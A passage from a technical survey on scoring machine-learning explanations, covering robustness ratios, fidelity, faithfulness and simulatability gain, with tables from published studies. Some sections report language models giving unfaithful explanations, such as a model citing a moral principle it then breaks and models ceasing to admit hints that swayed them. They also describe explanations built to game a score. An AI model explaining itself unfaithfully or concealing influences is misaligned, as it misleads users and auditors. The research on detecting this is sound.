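| Robust logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Several robust decision sets | 0.73 | 0.71 | 3% |

The robust logistic regression has the smallest drop in fidelity, but it agrees with the network only slightly more often than chance. LIME does just as well in the second district and much better in the first. The several decision sets are the best choice in this table because they have the highest fidelity in both districts.

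*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) uses the same ratio for image recognition. Its "relative corruption error" is a network's rise in error on corrupted images divided by the rise for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The benchmark averages this ratio over 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. By this measure, the later ResNet is less robust than AlexNet. The benchmark also gives a plain ratio of errors on the corrupted images, which is the better guide for choosing a network for poor-quality photographs.

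Gamma doesn't measure robustness when the old model's error does not rise. Suppose the mistyped records are easier, and the old tree makes 18 mistakes on them instead of 20. If the new tree goes from 16 mistakes to 20, the ratio is 4/(−2), or −2, which looks better than perfect even though the new tree got worse. If it goes from 16 to 12, the ratio is 2, which looks like a loss of robustness even though the tree improved. Definition 4.1 doesn't solve this problem, because no positive gamma satisfies it in the first case and every gamma up to 2 satisfies it in the second. If the old tree's rise is zero, the ratio is undefined.

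A small rise in mistakes can make gamma unreliable even when the rise is well above zero. Suppose mistyping made 12 of the old tree's correct answers wrong and two of its wrong answers correct. The rise of ten mistakes is then about 2.8 times its standard error, just below the factor of three that Franz recommends for an ordinary bootstrap. So the clinic would need more than 100 records for its gamma of 0.6 to be reliable.

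As with delta, she can fix this by reporting the errors beside the ratio, and here there are four. If the old model's rise in error is small compared with its uncertainty, she should leave out gamma and report only the errors.

### Defensive distillation

The only adversarial result in the IBM table is for defensive distillation, which has a delta of 1.27 and a gamma of 0.8. This method trains a network on the softened outputs of another network of the same size, using a very high temperature such as 100, and then runs the new network at a temperature of 1. Its inventors hoped it would protect networks against adversarial changes, and in early tests it cut the success rate of a known attack on a digit classifier from 95% to 0.5%.

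Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that defensive distillation had disabled the attack without making the network safer. Training at a high temperature had made the numbers entering the network's last step about 80 times larger. Attacks of this kind calculate how each pixel affects the result, and these effects came out misleading or vanished when the numbers were so large. When Carlini and Wagner divided the numbers by the temperature before calculating the effects, and made two other small changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing fewer than 5% of the pixels on average.

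A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three stronger attacks, all of which succeeded every time, with or without distillation. The distilled and undistilled networks both misclassified under 1% of unaltered digits, so dividing one attack success rate by the other gives a rough gamma.

| Attack | Success, ordinary network | Success, distilled network | Approximate gamma |
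|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 95% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Modified attack | 86% | 96.4% | 1.1 |
| Later attacks | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The same defence thus looks almost perfect or slightly harmful depending on the attack. The figure of 1.1 is a little unfair to distillation, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but an attacker would do the same. A low gamma from an attack designed for undefended models is weak evidence of robustness, and the researcher should check why the attack fails before crediting the procedure.

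The published 0.8 is probably a ratio of distances. Carlini and Wagner report that their attack had to change a digit by an average distance of 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one, and the ratio of the two is exactly 0.8. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the 0.8 as based on the two networks' accuracies on altered digits, but an attack that always succeeds leaves both accuracies at zero, which would put gamma very close to 1.

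On this reading, distillation forced the attacker to make changes about 25% larger, which Carlini and Wagner considered a marginal benefit. The distance rose more for small photographs, from 0.33 to 0.60, but the attack still succeeded on every one. When they varied the temperature between 1 and 100 on the digits, the distance did not visibly change (a correlation of −0.05), although the high temperature was supposed to provide the protection. The pair (1.27, 0.8) is therefore only of historical interest and does not show that defensive distillation can trade a little accuracy for robustness.

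### A robust model and a stable explanation

A researcher measures gamma by testing one finished model on two sets of data. Stability is a different property, namely whether the procedure would give a similar explanation if it had learned from slightly different data. To test it, a researcher runs the procedure twice and compares the results.

The clinic could have either property without the other. Suppose the clinic retrains its small tree on records with a few typing errors, and the new tree splits on distance from the clinic instead of how far ahead the patient booked. If the two are closely correlated, the tree might still make 16 mistakes. The receptionist would notice no difference, but a manager who had planned to shorten booking times because of the first tree would have reason to worry. Conversely, a procedure that always produces the same rule is stable even if the rule is useless.

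Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the two properties separately. Their method, ROPE, fits a surrogate to the worst case instead of the average one. For each training example, it searches for a small change to a few inputs that makes the surrogate disagree most with the complex model, and then adjusts the surrogate to reduce that disagreement. Using it does not require knowing in advance which shift will occur.

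To test robustness, they compared fidelity across two states for bail decisions, two school districts for graduation, and two counties for diabetes. ROPE's fidelity dropped by 0% to 7%, against 12% to 23% for LIME, MUSE and a third method, SHAP. The ROPE versions with several local models matched or beat the other methods on the original data, so their smaller drops were not due to low initial fidelity.

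To measure stability, the researchers added a little random noise to 5,000 artificial cases, built a second explanation and measured its similarity to the first. They compared the weights of linear models, and for decision sets they counted the rules and inputs that both versions shared. ROPE's pairs of explanations were 18% to 21% more similar than those of the other methods. ROPE thus improved both properties, but a researcher can't infer either from the other, so she should measure stability as well as gamma if people will read the explanation and act on it.

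### Interpretable models on shifted data

Three studies from 2026 tested models on tabular data under distribution shift. None of them passes information to a target model, so they give no gamma for any explanation procedure, but they help in choosing the hypothesis class and the complex model.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with a numerical outcome, they removed a quarter of the outcome's range from the training data and tested on that quarter. The ranking of methods stayed largely the same, with explainable boosting machines (a type of generalized additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) still among the best. Decision trees and polynomial regression fell, while the lasso held up comparatively well. The trees' fall is unsurprising, because a regression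 tree predicts averages of training outcomes and so cannot predict values outside their range. A tree is therefore a risky target model if outcomes are expected to be more extreme in use than in training.

For yes/no tasks, Billa and colleagues changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two, and found no clear ranking before or after the shift. Their main score for these tasks, F1, combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Like the error with flipped labels, F1 can change when the model doesn't. For example, if a model always finds 80% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives, raising the share of positives from 25% to 50% raises its F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, while its accuracy stays at 80%. A gamma based on F1 could therefore have a negative denominator for reasons unrelated to robustness.

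Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that whether interpretable models cope better with shifts than complex ones is largely an open question. They compared their additive model, built from smooth curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs, with LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees. On 40 datasets, they used a search algorithm to find a connected region in the middle of the data that was hard for models to predict, then held it out as the test set. The additive model's performance dropped less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006).

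This is good evidence that smooth curves help fill gaps in the training data. The study did not test cases where the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, so the evidence does not extend to them. The p-value concerns the size of the drop, so the levels of error also matter. The model is only moderately readable, since 20 inputs produce 190 possible pairs.

For the complex model, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models on three shifts. The models predicted loan repayment where the share of good borrowers had changed, lead in children's blood at a different level of household poverty, and voting in the American South after seeing only other regions. Models with a higher AUC on ordinary cases tended to have a higher AUC on shifted ones, but their AUC fell by no less.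 The group that the researchers class as trained on real data had the highest average AUC after the shift but also the largest average drop, 0.019, compared with 0.012 for the group trained on artificial data. Choosing the group with the smaller drop would therefore mean choosing the one that did worse on the shifted cases.

The drops in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Loza and colleagues write both that every model did worse after the shift and that a few improved slightly, an understandable inconsistency when the differences are this small. The ordinary test set for loans had only 278 borrowers, so an AUC of about 0.72 is uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction, as much as the largest drop in the study. If a target model's AUC dropped by 0.003 before it received information and by 0.009 afterwards, gamma would be 3, even though a test set of this size could not detect the difference.

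## Checking fidelity and faithfulness to the complex model

Delta and gamma describe the target model, and neither depends on whether the information is true of the complex model. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that under Definition 2.1 the procedure may "act as an oracle conjuring up useful information". Definition 2.2 brings in the complex model but still does not require the procedure to describe it correctly.

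Suppose a nurse at the clinic knows that patients without a car often miss appointments. She tells the receptionist that the large program relies on car ownership, and the receptionist's mistakes fall from 20 in 100 to 12. Delta is 0.6, but her explanation is wrong because the program has no data on cars. The error is harmless if the clinic only wants to fill its appointments, but it is a serious problem if a manager uses her account to judge whether the program treats poorer patients fairly.

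### Faithful or not, useful or not

An explanation can be faithful without being useful, and useful without being faithful.

| | Useful | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A small tree reveals that a cancer model uses an input no doctor would have in time | A printout of the several hundred trees in the clinic's program |
| Unfaithful | Random highlighted words look sensible only when the model is right | A model cites a moral principle and then breaks it |

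The cancer example comes from Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. They trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. One of the inputs was the time until the cancer returned, which was a mistake because it reveals the answer. They then extracted a small decision tree from the forest on each of ten splits of the data. The invalid input appeared in all ten trees and at the top of six, where anyone reading the tree could see it.

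The printout describes the clinic's program completely, but the receptionist could not use it. A programmer with a week to study it might, so whether a complete description is usable depends on who receives it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. If the system is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions, a user who accepts every answer makes 20 mistakes, while one who reverses the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted makes none. Delta is 0, the best possible value, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

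Such a system would have to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, so it is an oracle of the kind Definition 2.1 permits. Jacovi and Goldberg add that milder versions are plausible. If explanations look even slightly more convincing when the model is right, users will do better, whether or not the explanations are true.

The example of the broken principle comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

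### Counting errors against the complex model's outputs

A researcher can guard against oracles by changing the reference answers. If she counts an error whenever the target model's output differs from the complex model's, a fact about the world helps only to the extent that the complex model's outputs reflect it. Delta then measures the improvement in fidelity:

δ = (1 − fidelity after) / (1 − fidelity before).

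The entry for tree extraction in the IBM table is a delta of this kind. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, the complex model is a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from diagnoses, prescriptions and facts such as age. An ordinary algorithm for building trees had only 404 patients to learn from, and few of them reach the lower branches. The extraction procedure avoids this shortage by creating artificial patients:

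1. Fit a statistical distribution to the real patients' data.
2. For each branch, draw 1,000 artificial patients who would reach it.
3. Ask the forest for its prediction on each of them.
4. Choose the yes/no question that best separates the predictions.
5. Repeat at the branch where a further question helps most, until the tree reaches its size limit.

Fidelity was 0.85 for the ordinary tree and 0.94 for the extracted one, so the delta of 0.4 is (1 − 0.94)/(1 − 0.85). These fidelities are F1 scores, not the share of patients on whom tree and forest agree. The delta therefore equals the ratio of the two trees' disagreements with the forest only if both trees label the same number of patients high-risk.

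Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough artificial patients, the extracted tree converges to the one the same method would build with unlimited data. This is a guarantee against overfitting but not of high fidelity, since even the ideal tree of 31 nodes may be too small to imitate a forest.

High fidelity does not imply accuracy either. The extracted tree closely copies the forest, but the forest's F1 score against the patients' true outcomes was only 0.24. About 12% of the patients had diabetes, so labeling everyone high-risk would score almost as well, at about 0.21.

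A copy of a weak model can still help people find that model's faults. One part of the extracted tree labelled patients over 50 with high cholesterol as being at low risk of diabetes if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician said these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The forest and the data had the same pattern. A clinic that followed the forest might withdraw preventive care from people who needed it. Neither choice of reference answers measures this benefit, because the physician's task was to find a fault rather than to predict diabetes.

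Bastani and colleagues scored several pairs of trees both ways, and the results show how much the choice of reference answers matters. Both trees in each pair learned from the complex model's outputs, but only the extracted tree was also trained on artificial cases. The differences below are calculated from their scores.

| Task | Complex model | Delta, true outcomes | Delta, complex model's outputs |
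|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Origin of wines | Random forest | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Origin of wines | Neural network | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Student grades | Random forest | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Controller | 0.06 | 0.81 |

In the first four rows, the gain looks smaller when measured against true outcomes because the complex model makes mistakes too. For student grades, the forest's squared error was 4.47 and the ordinary tree's was 5.10, so even a perfect copy of the forest would have had a delta of 0.88.

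The pole-balancing task shows the opposite pattern. The extracted tree made the same move as the controller 86.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the ordinary tree, at 83.8%. But the controller earned 200 points, the extracted tree 190, and the ordinary tree 35.6. A few wrong moves at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. Where some disagreements do far more harm than others, the researcher should weight them by the harm they do or measure the outcome directly.

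### What agreement guarantees about the true error

For ordinary right-or-wrong predictions, fidelity does limit how far the target model's accuracy can be from the complex model's. Let d be the share of test cases on which the informed target model, M′, disagrees with the complex model, C. Their true error rates then differ by at most d:

|e(M′) − e(C)| ≤ d.

This holds because the two models are either both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so those cases cancel when one error is subtracted from the other. Let a be the share of cases that only the target model gets wrong, and b the share that only the complex model gets wrong. Then e(M′) − e(C) = a − b. The models disagree on every case counted in a or b, so a + b is at most d, and a − b must lie between −d and d.

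Suppose the complex model's error is 0.10 and its disagreement with the informed target model is 0.12. The target model's error is then at most 0.22. At least one model is wrong whenever the two disagree, so the disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their errors. The target model's error is therefore at least 0.02, a tighter limit than the −0.02 given by the inequality. The error is 0.02 if 10 of every 12 disagreements correct a mistake by the complex model, and 0.22 if all 12 are new mistakes.

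This range is wide. If the target model's error was 0.20 before it received the information, its delta on true outcomes could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1, so 88% agreement does not even guarantee an improvement. The guarantee requires a disagreement smaller than the complex model's initial lead. More precisely,

gap closed ≥ 1 − d / (e(M) − e(C)).

With a lead of 0.10 and a disagreement of 0.04, the target model must have closed at least 60% of the gap.

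In the clinic, the informed tree disagreed with the large program on 14 of 100 records. The tree made 16 mistakes and the program made 10. The tree was wrong in ten of the disagreements and the program in four, which accounts for the tree's six extra mistakes. Someone who knew only the program's error and the tree's fidelity could have concluded only that the tree made between 4 and 24 mistakes.

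For squared errors, the same argument applies to the square roots. The extracted tree for student grades had a squared error of 0.40 against the forest, so the tree's squared error against the true grades must be between about 2.2 and 7.5. It was measured at 4.70. The bound does not apply to F1 scores or to the points earned in the pole-balancing task, where one different move changes every later position.

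### Normalized simulatability gain

A text that explains one decision makes no predictions of its own, so a researcher cannot compute its fidelity directly. She can instead give it to a simulator and count how often the simulator predicts the complex model's output. Mayne and colleagues call their version of this score normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

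This is delta in another form. The simulator is the target model, and the complex model's outputs are the reference answers. Let e₀ be the simulator's error without the explanation and e₁ its error with it. Accuracy is 1 minus error, so

NSG = (e₀ − e₁) / e₀ = 1 − e₁/e₀ = 1 − δ.

If the complex model always gives the same output for the same input, its error against its own outputs is zero, so NSG also equals the gap closed.

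Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Six of their seven datasets contain records about people, such as heart patients, employees who might resign and bank customers. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas like the one with the car. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. In the six datasets of records, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features.

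The complex model answered the first question and explained its answer. A simulator then received both questions and that answer, and predicted how the complex model would answer the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Five language models served as simulators, and the researchers averaged their results.

| Model explaining itself | Simulators' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | Delta |
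|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 0.716 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 0.692 |

Gains were positive for all 18 models, with Qwen 3 0.6B the lowest and Gemma 3 4B the highest. The best explanations removed about a third of the simulators' mistakes. Simulators predicted Gemini 3 Flash more accurately than Gemma 3 4B, both with and without explanations, but Gemini's gain was smaller because its behaviour was already easier to guess without them.

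The gain, like any difference, depends on the starting point. In a variant with the Qwen models, the simulator began with only the second question and then received the first question, its answer and the explanation. This change moved Qwen 3 0.6B from the smallest gain in its family to the largest, because the model gives almost the same answer to everything, so seeing one answer makes the others much easier to predict.

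Scores also depend on the simulator. With Qwen3-32B as the simulator, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a delta of 0.66. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a delta of 0.77, although it answered fewer questions. The five simulators produced mostly similar rankings of the models' self-explanations, so rankings are safer to compare across studies than scores. A low gain may also mean that the simulator solved the task itself and ignored the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this shortcut.

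Some complex models give different answers when asked the same question again, so no explanation of a single answer can make them fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models to estimate the highest NSG that a perfect simulator could reach, which was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' measured NSGs were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but these were 46% and 38% of the estimated maximums.

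NSG varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30.4% (a delta of 1.30), so simulators would have done better without them.

Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, after which all five simulators predicted wrongly. The share ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B. An explanation counts even if the simulators would have been wrong without it, so the share probably includes some cases that were just hard to predict. Counting how often all five were wrong without explanations would show how many of the errors the explanations caused.

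### Explanations written by other models

A positive NSG could have a cause other than faithfulness. Any sensible explanation might help the simulator by giving it more context or making the original answer look well founded. Simulators often expected the answer to change when it did not, and for Qwen3-32B, explanations cut this error from 38.8% of such cases to 20.4%. An explanation could produce that improvement just by giving strong reasons for the original answer.

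Mayne and colleagues tested the idea by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the first question. The simulators came from neither family. The last column below is calculated from the two gains, with the substitute explanations as the baseline.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other models' explanations | Delta, own against others' |
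|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 0.94 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 0.96 |

Models' own explanations produced a larger gain in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain. A model can therefore produce most of the gain that NSG measures without access to the process it is supposed to describe. Some of those explanations may have happened to be accurate, since models trained on similar text may use similar criteria. Even so, who wrote the explanation accounts for between two and four percentage points of the gain.

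One pair of explanations shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been at the company longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted a model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

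Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves that an observer of their inputs and outputs could not obtain. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the models that wrote the substitute explanations were explaining their own answers and had not seen how the other model answered anything else. A stricter test would show an outside model a few hundred of the complex model's answers and ask it to explain the next one. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge in their summary that models may have learned facts about themselves in training, without observing their own reasoning.

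### Whether predictive value is faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues base NSG on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Even if that is right, an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. For example, the explanation that cites distance from the clinic helps an observer predict the large program's output, but the program relies on missed visits.

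Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also rule out true outcomes as reference answers, since a faithful explanation must account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. In their view, the existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

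- Two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way. Tests of fidelity depend on this, as do tests in which people simulate the model.
- A model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of similar cases should then be similar too.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A researcher can then delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

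NSG depends on the first assumption, which does not hold in general. Two programs can add the same numbers in different orders and always reach the same total. A poor score is therefore good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but an explanation with a high score can still describe the process wrongly. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) likewise distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the models reach them.

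When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the forest for the diabetes task, using 2,000 artificial patients per branch, any two trees shared on average only 52% of their questions. With 20,000 artificial patients, they shared 67%. The trees cannot all correctly describe the forest's process, however well each one predicts its outputs.

Mayne and colleagues reply by arguing that people mainly want explanations in order to understand how a model will behave in similar cases, so a test of prediction measures what matters. They also use the swapped explanations as evidence that NSG reflects something specific to the model. Their choice of test cases supports this reply, because the records in a pair differ in at most two features. Some pairs will therefore separate inputs that usually go together, such as distance and missed visits, and an explanation that cites the wrong one will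 then lead to wrong predictions. But pairs of real records seldom include unusual combinations of inputs, and two accounts of a model often differ on those combinations.

Their reply is convincing for someone who needs to predict the model's output on cases like those in the test, but less so for someone who wants to know whether the model used a forbidden input or how it will behave on unfamiliar cases.

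Predictive value also depends on how readable the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The explanations had the higher NSG, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The chains of thought may contain more of the truth, but a simulator has to find the relevant part. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. On that view, a true explanation could still score badly if its reader cannot use it.

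An explanation can also support good predictions while omitting something important. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. They added hints such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to multiple-choice questions, and selected about 100 questions per model where the hint changed the answer. They then compared NSG with two other measures. One is how often the explanation states that the model used the hint. The other is the correlation between how much each part of the question affects the answer and how often the explanation mentions it.

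| Measure | Model | Ordinary answers | Told to ignore opinions | Unmentioned parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| NSG | Gemma-4-12B | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Correlation | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Correlation | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Hint admitted | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Hint admitted | Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

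The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method. It deletes from the question everything that the model's first explanation did not credit, then has the model answer again. This changes the answer to fit the explanation instead of correcting the explanation, and it guarantees a perfect score for admitting hints. All three measures rank it first, though its NSG is uncertain (for Qwen, the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.47).

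The instruction to ignore opinions improved NSG and the correlation for both models, but the models almost stopped acknowledging the hints that still swayed them. This may be because acknowledging a hint would show that the model had not followed the instruction. A researcher who used only NSG would have recommended the instruction to an auditor looking for hidden influences, and the auditor would then have found fewer of them.

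*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any readable explanation is a compressed account, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. This argument is fair for minor influences but less persuasive when the missing hint decided the answer, as it did for the questions that Luo and colleagues selected.

Access to a model's internal workings does not necessarily improve predictions of its behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to find odd behaviour in language models and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model's coding error seemed to come from misleading parameter names, so renaming the parameters should prevent it. A second language model then predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that read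 the first model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits, and do not treat their system's written explanations as true even when the experiments support them.

The difference between prediction and faithfulness matters more once developers train models on the score. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that lets a simulator predict its answers to altered questions. They separately test whether the reasoning reveals the influence of planted cues. Without that test, a rise in the score could mean only that the model had learned to write for the simulator.

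Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation summarizes the model and leaves things out, so the two will always diverge on some input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or type of case. NSG partly does this, because it is a graded score that researchers can report separately for each task.

Comparing an input's role in an explanation with its effect on the complex model gets closer to the model's own process. Bastani and colleagues did this for forests that predict student grades out of 20. Seven of the ten extracted trees used the student's gender. In the forests behind those seven trees, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.49 points, compared with 0.25 in the other three. The trees therefore tended to include gender when it mattered more, but its absence from a tree did not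 show that the forest ignored it. Part of each difference may also come from other inputs that vary with gender.

For diabetes, they checked the conclusions that a reader would draw from the explanation. They asked four questions, such as whether quitting smoking would lower a certain patient's predicted risk, and compared the answers from the explanation with how the forest's prediction changed when they changed that input. The extracted tree led to the right answer on all four questions, and a competing rule list on three. Four questions are too few to rank the two methods, but a researcher could run the same check with several hundred.

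## Tests in which a machine receives the explanation

In the tests below, the simulator is a machine, so it can answer thousands of questions about a model, where a person would tire of answering several hundred. The main design choice is when to give it explanations. It can study explanations of past cases and then be tested on new cases without any, or it can also receive an explanation of each new case.

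Suppose the clinic's large program highlights part of a patient's record to explain each prediction. A simulator that sees highlights only in training has to learn from them what the program relies on. If it also sees them at test time, the highlights can simply encode the prediction. For example, the program could highlight the first line of the record for every patient it expects to attend and the second line for every patient it expects to miss the appointment. The simulator would then predict the program's output perfectly without learning anything about how the program decides.

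### Explanations in training only

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, withhold explanations at test time. They compare the simulator to someone applying to graduate school, who studies past applications and the committee's decisions, perhaps with the committee's reasons, and then tries to predict new decisions. They call the complex model the teacher, T, and the simulator the student, S. The test has four steps:

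1. Run the teacher on a set of texts and record its outputs.
2. Train one student on the texts and outputs.
3. Train an identical student on the same texts and outputs plus the explanations.
4. Give both students new texts without explanations and count how often each matches the teacher.

The simulation accuracy, A, is the share of new texts x for which S(x) = T(x). The value of the explanations is

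A(with explanations) − A(without explanations),

and delta is again the ratio of the two error rates.

The test still has a loophole, because a teacher's "explanation" could consist of all its internal weights. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only explanations that a person could read, such as highlighted words, and use several students built differently from the teacher.

The student also needs a way to learn from highlights. Attention regularisation penalises the student when its attention, the weight it gives to each word, falls outside the highlighted words. Multitask learning trains the student to predict both the highlighted words and the teacher's output.

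Pruthi and colleagues first checked the method with human teachers, who had labelled film reviews as positive or negative and marked the passages that supported their labels. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, a delta of 0.76. With 1,200 reviews the delta was 0.85, because explanations help less when the student has more examples. The student's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the marks at random (a correlation of −0.72).

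They then used the language model BERT as the teacher and compared seven methods of highlighting, each limited to 10% of the words in a review. The methods mostly highlighted different words. One pair shared 49% of their highlighted words, but no other pair shared more than 30%. The table shows some of the results for two students. One is another BERT model, which learned from 1,000 reviews by attention regularisation. The other is a BiLSTM, an older type of network, which learned from 4,000 reviews by multitask learning. The deltas are calculated from the published accuracies.

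| Highlighted words | BERT student | Delta | BiLSTM student | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | | 71.1% | |
| Random | 90.6% | 1.11 | 75.8% | 0.84 |
| Code for the output | 82.8% | 2.02 | 77.4% | 0.78 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 1.02 | 77.1% | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 0.87 | 78.8% | 0.73 |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 0.72 | 78.1% | 0.76 |

The code highlights the first tenth of the words if the teacher's output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. It would earn a perfect score in a test that supplied explanations for new cases, but it doubled the BERT student's errors in the test by Pruthi and colleagues. They conclude that their test resists this kind of gaming.

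The BiLSTM student's results weaken that conclusion. Random highlights raised its accuracy by almost five points, and the code did slightly better than LIME. With 8,000 reviews, the code's advantage over no highlights shrank to 0.6 points. Perhaps the extra training task helped this student whatever the highlights contained. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline than no highlights. Against that baseline, the BiLSTM student's delta is 0.88 for integrated gradients and 0.95 for LIME.

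The ranking of the methods also depends on the student. Across all combinations of student and learning method, the average rank correlation was 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, although it reached 0.95 when only settings such as the student's size changed. The results also differ from those of tests that delete the highlighted words or keep only those words. LIME came first on both, probably because it works by deleting words.

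Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the teacher's output on 20 without explanations. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews. The crowdworkers' accuracy was 75% after random highlights, 69% after the teacher's attention and 68% after LIME. The study was too small to distinguish the three (the lowest p-value was 0.14), so it neither supports nor refutes the ranking obtained with the machine.

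### Tuning the explanations for the student

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, use the student's accuracy to improve the explanations themselves. Let θ be the student's settings and φ the settings of the program that produces the explanations. The method solves two problems, one inside the other:

θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises the average of L_sim + β × L_expl on the training cases,

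φ* = the φ that minimises the average of L_sim for the student θ*(φ) on other cases.

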